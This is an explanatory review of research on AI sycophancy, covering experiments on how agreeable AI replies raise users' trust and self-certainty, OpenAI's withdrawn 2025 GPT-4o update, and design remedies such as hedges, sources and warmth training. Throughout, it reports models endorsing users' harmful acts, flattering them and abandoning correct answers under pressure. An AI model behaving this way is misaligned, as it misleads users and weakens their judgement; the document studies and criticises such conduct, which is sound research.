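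The experiment also provides little evidence that a shared history gives an AI more influence. Citing the user's earlier reasons had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning the decision. All six groups had worked on the first letter with the assistant, so no group used an unfamiliar one for comparison. People may have sent the substituted letter because they trusted an assistant they had already told their reasons, or because they would have skimmed a letter from any assistant.

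## Why people trust an AI that agrees with them

In most experiments, people trust an AI more when it agrees with them. Vanity may be part of the reason, but even people without vanity would tend to trust it more.

Suppose Maria is 80% sure that Toronto is further north than Milan. Her new assistant is either good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time), and she thinks the two are equally likely. If the assistant says Toronto, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is good from 50% to about 60%. If it says Milan, she should lower her estimate to about 34%. Her reasoning is sound, but Milan is actually further north, so she trusts the assistant more after it makes a mistake.

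Now suppose she allows for a third kind of assistant, one that agrees with whatever the user thinks, and gives each kind a one-in-three chance. Hearing "Toronto" then raises the chance that the assistant is a yes-man to 45% but leaves the chance that it is good at 33%, so agreement no longer gives her a reason to trust it more. The numbers are invented, but they suggest checking whether people in each experiment had any reason to suspect a yes-man.

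### How often models take the user's side

In their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

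When users asked for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 49% more often. This gap seems to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%. If so, the average model endorsed the user's action almost 90% of the time. The models also sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

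These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. On the harmful acts, the median model gave a clear verdict only 1,432 times. If each model answered all 6,560 prompts, the median model explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of them, not the half that the headline rate suggests. That is still a lot of approval for things like forgery. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts.

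In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter printed in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison. Meng argued that online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to someone they know, and that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answered that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had compared AI with outsiders because many people see it as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results when paid online raters did the judging. They left open whether friends would flatter more or less than strangers. The blogger Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

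Meng is probably right that your friends take your side more often than Reddit does. But this objection concerns only how sycophantic AI is compared with people. The experiments on how sycophancy affects users compared one AI reply with another, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four conflicts. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds.

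The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic AI, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
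| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, people felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. In the tone experiment and the live chat, their trust in the AI rose by 6% to 9%, and they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

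Agreement therefore changed people's view of themselves more than their view of the AI. The effects were weakest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already thought about them and knew things the AI didn't. The results for real conflicts may also be the best guide to ordinary use.

Most of these results show what people said they would do, but the messages they wrote are closer to actual behaviour. In those messages, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and this omission may have caused some of the harm.

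The main weakness is that the researchers had no neutral AI for comparison. The sycophantic AI may have scored higher on trust partly because people disliked being told they had behaved badly and so trusted the critical AI less. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did use a neutral AI, which gave several perspectives without taking sides and had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one. However, its main finding concerns people's dealings with each other, not their trust in AI.

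### Tone and the AI label

In the experiment with 804 people, a warm, informal tone and a machine-like one had much the same effect on how people judged the conflict. An experiment of this size could have missed a quarter-point difference between the two tones, but not a difference big enough to cancel a two-point effect.

On the usual reading of the estimates, agreement raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like and by almost nothing when it was warm. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and tone had no detectable effect on trust in the AI's ability, on the reply's rated quality or on users' intentions to return. An AI that agrees warmly may therefore seem slightly less honest than one that agrees in a machine-like tone, without being any less persuasive.

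The experiment with 801 people used only the machine-like replies. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. People who believed it came from an AI rated it 1.09 points lower on integrity and 0.56 points lower on ability, and were less likely to want to return. But they were just as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

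In one of the clearest examples of trust falling without a matching loss of influence, a label lowered people's trust in the adviser by a full point but left the advice about as persuasive as before. This is a discouraging result for laws that rely on telling people they are talking to a machine. However, the label included no information about flattery. In terms of Maria's reasoning, it may have made people think the adviser was less competent without making them suspect it was a yes-man.

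### When people notice the flattery

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) found that agreement can also make an AI look fake. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot began with the arguments on both sides and asked for the user's opinion. It then either adopted that opinion and argued for it, or kept presenting both sides. Its tone was either complimentary, with phrases like "You're absolutely right!", or neutral and professional.

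Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, out of 7:

| | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more so (p = 0.033 for the interaction). In their comments, 26 of the people who had talked to the complimentary, agreeable version were sceptical of it. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. In contrast, a man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it had done so because he was making good points.

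Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust in a neutral AI and lowers it in a flattering one, but their evidence is indirect. They estimated how much agreement affected trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise through authenticity, and this effect was 0.16 points lower with compliments than without. But agreement also made people less irritated and defensive, which added about 0.25 points to the same measure of trust. So the flattering chatbot may have gained more trust by agreeing than it lost by seeming insincere.

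Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. It is a little surprising that such a small difference could reverse the effect of agreement, and someone should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the result. Still, it is consistent with the integrity result in *Science*, where the AI also seemed to get more credit for agreeing when its tone was cold.

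*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) shows a clearer fall in trust. In its experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. They answered each question before and after they could consult an AI, which they had to do for the first question but not for the other two. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with everything and praise the user. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the agreeable version.

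"Following" an AI that always agrees with you is hard to define. If it endorses your first guess, you follow it by keeping that guess, which you might have done anyway. If you stop consulting it, you lose nothing, because it gives you no information. The gap shows that many people correctly found the agreeable version useless.

The questionnaires are more informative about trust. After each question, Carro showed the correct answer to half of each group. Among people with the agreeable AI, trust fell significantly if they saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests that people need to see an AI's errors before they trust it less, but Carro concludes that trust fell whether or not people could check the answers.

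Carro's reading has some merit. The experiment had only about 25 people in each half, so it could easily have missed a real fall in trust. Of the 16 people who kept using the agreeable AI without seeing the correct answers, 15 said it was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 of them said this was because it agreed with them. These people kept using the AI even though they had noticed the flattery on their own.

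But this AI's agreeableness was exaggerated, as Carro acknowledges, and many participants blamed its behaviour on the customised version and would happily have gone back to normal ChatGPT. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some of them because the AI had answered accurately when it wasn't supposed to, so the results leave out people who had a better experience with it.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, looked for the point at which an AI's agreement starts to reduce trust. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with an AI reply at one of five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings of trust and competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. The fall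 was steeper for work conflicts than for some personal ones, and in disputes about personal relationships, readers found the hyper-sycophantic replies warmer than the sycophantic ones.

The curve is plausible, but the study's procedure helped produce it. For each reply, participants also rated statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Anyone who has to rate that statement repeatedly will start looking for flattery. Participants could also compare replies that ranged from restrained to gushing. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a row with their sister isn't prompted to look for flattery and has no such range of replies to compare.

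### Why the results conflict

The best explanation for this trust is that people in the *Science* experiments had little chance of noticing a mistake by the AI. They had no correct answer to check its replies against, and it never contradicted itself. Most people who think they behaved well will see nothing odd in a reply that agrees with them.

In the other experiments, the AI's tendency to agree was easier to notice. Carro's AI agreed with every guess, and half of its users then saw the right answers. Sun and Wang's chatbot gave a balanced introduction but stopped being balanced as soon as the user expressed an opinion. Yu and Rau more or less told people what to look for.

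However, noticing an inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot changed its position just as readily as the complimentary one and seemed more authentic as a result. If someone presents both sides and then adopts your view, you may conclude that you persuaded them. Praise seems to undermine that conclusion, perhaps because it suggests that they agreed for some reason other than the quality of your argument.

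The experiments also compared the agreeable AI with different alternatives. The *Science* study used an AI that told people they were wrong, while Carro used ordinary ChatGPT, which could answer the questions. An agreeable AI looks good more easily next to a critical one than next to a useful one. Only Carro varied whether people could see the errors, and that part of the experiment was small, so no study has yet separated the effect of seeing errors from the effect of the comparison.

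Even when there are errors to find, people may not connect them with flattery. Yu and Rau describe research by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic models made it harder for users to correct their misconceptions, even when the users didn't clearly recognise that the AI was agreeing too much.

### Ordinary assistants already agree a lot

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people respond to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

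All four did equally well on a general knowledge test. They differed when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer:

| Version | Questions right after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred Americans then each used one of these versions to discuss three political questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 against 4.41). They also found it the least respectful version, although it was instructed to be respectful.

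Users trusted the two sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain suggest this is because the ordinary version was already so agreeable. On tests of agreement, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. A company might gain nothing by making such an assistant more sycophantic, but could lose some goodwill by making it firmer.

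The strongly sycophantic version didn't lose any trust either, even though it gave in on more than nine out of ten factual questions in the earlier test. Its users discussed plastics bans and working hours, so they never saw it abandon a correct answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether people prefer an AI that they can see is inaccurate.

The objective version's tone may also have annoyed people, since its instructions changed its tone as well as its opinions. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two effects. The objective version did make people think again to some extent, which is arguably useful even if they may not appreciate it. Confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, against 3.6% with the ordinary one, though people changed their opinions about equally often with both.

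In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were no better or worse. This is somewhat reassuring about sycophancy in simple writing tasks, although a complaint about the wrong headphones leaves little room for critical feedback to improve it.

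### The commercial incentive

In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist not involved in the *Science* study, compared the commercial appeal of flattery to that of social media, since both keep people coming back by learning what appeals to them. But the *Science* experiments measured only whether people said they would return, and people are not very good at predicting what they will do.

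Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, measured actual use. In December 2025 they worked with Agnes AI, a Singapore platform that answers questions and makes images, videos, slides and reports. The platform randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, empathetic and engaging persona or a concise, neutral one. Both personas ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts.

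Over 18 days, users with the warm persona had 24.2% more chat rounds (a user's message and the reply to it), had 8.1% more sessions and created 12.3% more files. The average user had about 11 rounds in total, so the warm persona added only two or three.

The warm persona's effect depended on what people had come for. In the first session, it had no significant effect on those who began by asking for a task. Those who began by looking for information had 15.9% more rounds and created 18.7% more files than with the neutral persona, while those who began by socialising had 16.0% more rounds but didn't create significantly more files. The gap widened in later sessions for the socialisers, who came back for 49.4% more sessions with the warm persona.

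Li and colleagues measured use, not trust, and they didn't check whether the warm persona agreed with people more or whether its answers were right. People might talk more to an assistant because they believe it, because they enjoy it, or because its replies invite another message. The extra files suggest that some of them got something useful out of it. One of the researchers works for the company behind the platform, which has an interest in the result, but it isn't obvious which result would suit the company, since every extra round uses computing power. Li and colleagues also point out that the most engaging persona may not be the most valuable.

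### OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o

OpenAI found in April 2025 that following user feedback could make a model too agreeable. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

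OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

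OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

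This is roughly what Cheng and colleagues warn of, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which would be surprising if people simply liked flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that such conversations can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". One explanation is that people who rate a single reply have no reason to suspect that the model agrees too readily, but people who use it for a weekend and compare notes online soon do. OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

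Many users were upset when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back. It also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases like "good question", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That is possible, but it would help to see the tests, because researchers have since found that training models for warmth can make them more sycophantic.

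Commercial pressure also played a part. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Flattery alone doesn't explain why these users wanted GPT-4o back. The version they missed was not the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and OpenAI mentioned creative work as well as "conversational style and warmth" when explaining why it had restored the model. But some users were clearly attached to it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), one wrote about being told "I love you": "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it."

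When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. This small group was committed enough to influence how OpenAI designed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A company that watches for complaints will hear much more from people who have lost a companion than from people whose assistant wrongly told them they had nothing to apologise for.

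## Design choices that tie trust to reliability

A design choice ties trust to reliability if it makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. Plain wording doesn't clearly do this. In the quiz experiment, people seemed to accept fewer wrong answers from the neutral chatbot than from the warm one, but also fewer right ones.

A design choice that makes users less likely to accept both right and wrong answers can still be worthwhile if errors are common or harmful. Suppose an AI gets 90 answers in 100 right, and a warning makes users ten percentage points less likely to accept any answer. For every 100 answers, they then reject nine more right ones and one more wrong one. The warning helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of drug doses, but probably not of film recommendations.

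### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI can warn people that a particular answer may be wrong by hedging, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's Milan." In the REL-A.I. betting game, hesitant wording changed reliance far more than greetings did, but players had to bet without seeing the answers.

Researchers have also tested hedges by giving 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and showing most of them an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw some answers that began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and another saw some that began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

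People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of those who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly higher than with no hedges. People without the AI did best (74.2%), so the first-person hedges roughly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

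| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The first-person hedge comes close to passing the test, since its three-point loss on right answers was smaller than its eight-point gain on wrong ones. But in signal detection terms, people were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with it (d′ = 1.29) as without it (1.26). They were somewhat worse with the impersonal hedge (0.91) than without it (1.18). These comparisons are exploratory and involve few questions, but they suggest that a hedge mainly makes people warier of an answer, whether or not it is correct.

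The first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), which is a commercial disadvantage. People did not consider it less trustworthy, and the "I" didn't make it seem more human.

If a hedge only makes people warier, its value depends on which answers are hedged. In a hypothetical example, an AI gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong, and hedges on 20 of them overall. With nothing else to go on, people accept 90% of unhedged answers and 60% of hedged ones. If the hedges fall at random, people accept 84% of both the right and the wrong answers, so the hedges make them more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 14 of the 20 hedges fall on wrong answers, people accept 88% of the right answers and 69% of the wrong ones.

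### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

By default, most models are poor at matching how confident they sound to how likely they are to be right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how confident various hedges sound, then checked whether models used more confident wording for right answers than for wrong ones. On this measure, 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

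GPT-5-mini scored 76% on one set of factual questions but only 54% and 57% on two others. When the researchers told it to hedge when uncertain, its scores rose to 81%, 60% and 67%. They also improved a smaller model by fine-tuning it on hedged answers. Developers can therefore make hedges more informative with little effort, though many errors still appear in confident language at these scores.

A model might also have its own scale for uncertainty words. For example, it could use "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, and users could in principle learn this. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They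 then defined the meaning of "perhaps" for each model and task as the average confidence of all the sentences containing it.

The meanings of hedges were fairly stable within a task but changed between tasks. For GPT-5, a hedge's meaning on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on similar questions with an average error of 11 percentage points, but the error was 26 points on a different set. A user who learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" from history questions could therefore badly misjudge the model's confidence when asking about medicine.

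Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors (8 and 12 points), but this was partly because its hedges all meant nearly the same thing. Much of the apparent order in models' hedging also came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, Qwen3-32B's consistency in ranking its hedges across tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect.

People, however, respond strongly to small differences between hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 92% for "I'm quite sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the range is wide. If a model uses "pretty sure" and "quite sure" more or less interchangeably, it changes how much people rely on its answers for no good reason. Developers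 might do better to teach a model one hedge and when to use it than a whole scale of hedges.

Even a perfectly consistent hedge would not reveal every error. Liu and Cohan measured whether a model keeps giving the same answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer, such as Toronto, every time. Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the latest one tested, may hedge better.

### Numbers and colours

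An AI could also give its reliability as a number or mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Kellij and Kerstholt tested both in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, a study at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. Their 606 participants watched a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a fire. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language. Some participants were told beforehand that it was about 75% reliable. Others were told this and also saw each of its statements in dark blue (about 75% certain) or light blue (about 25% certain). The rest were told nothing about its reliability.

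Neither the language nor the reliability information significantly changed people's trust, which averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in all six groups. Neither changed their decisions about sending a team into the building.

The information may have had no effect because it was close to what people already assumed. Those who were told nothing about the chatbot's reliability guessed that it was about 69% reliable, and the others were told 75%. Many of the others also missed the information. Only 51% of those who received just the figure, and 62% of those who also saw the colours, later remembered receiving any. Kellij and Kerstholt did not compare how people acted on true and false statements, so the study can't show whether colour coding led people to rely more on the true ones.

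One possible drawback of human-like language is that participants remembered slightly fewer facts from the human-like chatbot, especially if they had also received reliability information. This may be entirely because it used more words to say the same things. People who can't recall a fact, such as which floor is on fire, will struggle to notice when the chatbot gets it wrong.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

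Giving people a way to check an answer seems to work better than telling them how sure the AI is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from Theta, the fictitious AI that later appeared in the companion experiment, and half of these answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

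| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 pp |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 pp |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 pp |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 pp |

The first two gaps are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

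Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources tied trust more closely to reliability, raising acceptance of right answers by six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Assistants usually explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation that includes sources. Adding sources to an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about two points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about six.

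Showing sources without an explanation protects people better when the AI is wrong but makes them reject more of its right answers. On these figures, people would do better with both whenever the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, which should be true of most assistants on most questions.

Careful reading can't explain most of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. So even people who opened a source usually accepted the wrong answer. They may also have been more careful to begin with.

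Conditions were favourable because the sources were all real and mostly accurate. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. If an AI invents its sources, or cites pages that don't support its claims, links could lead people to accept more errors. In the quiz experiment, people who visited more websites were no more accurate, probably because the same mistakes were common online.

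Kim and colleagues also examined self-contradictory answers. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictions, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. But only three wrong answers had contradictions, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

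Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would tie trust to reliability only if contradictions are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. That was true in this experiment, where no right answers contained contradictions. In the companion experiment, half of the right answers also contained them, and people became warier of those answers too.

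### Questions that make people feel understood

Some assistants ask a question or two before they answer, such as whether you would rather install a lock yourself or have someone do it. These questions make the answer more useful. They also affect how users relate to the assistant, since people tend to feel understood by someone who asks what they want. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions make users less careful.

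In one study, 180 people faced everyday decisions, each with three firm requirements. One decision was choosing a smart lock, which had to be in place within a week. The AI either answered straight away or asked two questions first. Two of its three answers broke a requirement, for example by recommending a lock with a two-week delivery time.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
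| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Clarifying questions fail the test, though not badly. People accepted more answers, both correct and faulty, as they seemed to with the warm quiz chatbot, and were about as good at telling the two apart as they were without the questions. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers fitted people's preferences better after the questions.

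The questions did make people more likely to miss faults in whatever the AI had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with such a fault, but only 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere. If the AI had asked who should install the lock, they apparently assumed that it had got the rest of the installation right. A developer could try having the assistant list each requirement beside the part of the answer that meets it. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that, but it would make a two-week delivery harder to overlook.

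### Less human-like wording

Critics of human-like design want assistants to sound less like people, which first requires a way to measure how human a text sounds. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, used GPT-2 to estimate how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said":

HumT(text) = log [ P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said") ]

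A positive score means the text is more typical of a person. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. The method doesn't use a list of human-like words, so it can detect combinations of pronouns, small talk and opinions that such a list would miss.

In AI-written text, the score correlated strongly with a similar measure of social closeness (0.87) and much less with warmth (0.45). A developer who lowers the score will therefore mostly make an assistant more distant and, to a lesser extent, colder.

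DumT is a method for lowering the score. Cheng and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The trained model sounded less human and did better overall on a standard benchmark, though worse on the part that tests chat. A version trained on 500 ordinary preference pairs improved about as much, so the gain probably came from learning people's preferences in general.

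People then compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts, chosen because the difference in tone was clear. They preferred the less human-like answer for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, which is not a significant difference. Those who preferred the less human-like answers found them more informative and less wordy. One objected to "the AI implying that it's sorry". Others liked the original answers because they were friendly.

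So a company could probably make an assistant sound less human without annoying its users much. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure reliance, so it is unknown whether this would help users avoid errors. The experiments on "I", names and roles give little reason to expect a large benefit.

Lowering the score might do harm by removing hedges. Xiao and colleagues list "maybe" among human-like cues. In an example that Cheng and colleagues take from earlier research, "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" sounds more human than "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." A model that learns to avoid sounding human could learn to state everything without hedging, so developers who use DumT should check that the model still hedges when hedging is warranted.

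### Training a model to be warm and correct people

The alternative is to keep the warmth and train the model to correct people anyway. Suppose Maria has been revising for a geography exam and writes, "I've been at this for hours and I feel so stupid. Toronto is further north than Milan, isn't it?" A good reply might be:

> It's Milan, at about 45.5° north compared with Toronto's 43.7°. Toronto's winters are much colder, so it's an easy mistake to make. Hours of revision would wear anyone out, and getting this wrong doesn't make you stupid.

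The reply corrects the mistake in the first sentence and gives figures that Maria can check. It expresses sympathy for her tiredness and low opinion of herself but doesn't endorse her claim about Toronto. It also doesn't imply that the AI has ever revised for an exam.

A system prompt can encourage such replies, as Pulipaka and colleagues' combined accuracy-and-warmth prompt did. Their accuracy-only prompt often made models seriously cold, and 51% of the new failures of empathy scored 3 or 4 on their severity scale.

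Prompts work less well on older and smaller models. Shi and colleagues wrote several prompts that limited when a model should be warm, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. Under the best of them, GPT-4o-mini still chose the sycophantic answer 89% of the time, and Llama-8b 77%.

They had more success with training that matched the tone to the task. They trained models on 4,803 examples, with direct replies for maths, logic and law, professional replies for medicine and safety, warm replies for emotional support, and firm replies to people who wanted agreement. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests with warm replies throughout. The table shows scores on a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure.

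| | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models were more honest after training with matched tones than after training with constant warmth, though two were still less honest than before training. The two kinds of training led to similar empathy scores on a test of counselling replies. Constant warmth nearly always scored higher on other measures of empathy, so matching the tone loses some warmth.

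Matched tones did much less to reduce sycophancy. In the researchers' test, Llama-8b resisted the sycophantic answer 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. The honesty test and the models are small, so a developer of a large assistant would need to repeat the experiment. The developer would also need to choose the tone for each message, because Maria's message about Toronto is both a factual question and a plea for comfort.

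Developers also need a good measure of the warmth they want to keep. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of several replies to the same question, then checked whether a warmth score, calculated the same way as HumT, favoured the higher-rated reply in each pair. The score agreed with people's ratings only 31% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, agreed 80% of the time. A model trained to raise such a score might sound chummy without showing any understanding of the user's problem.

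When Shi and colleagues rewarded one small model directly for empathy in a preliminary experiment, it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. They conclude that developers have to target sycophancy explicitly and can't expect a better tone to fix it.

### Laws that require disclosure

Lawmakers have focused on making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed some other rules but left the substance of these transparency duties unchanged, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin.

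Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. The law firm Reed Smith says another paragraph of the article covers systems that recognise emotions. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the article on 20 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

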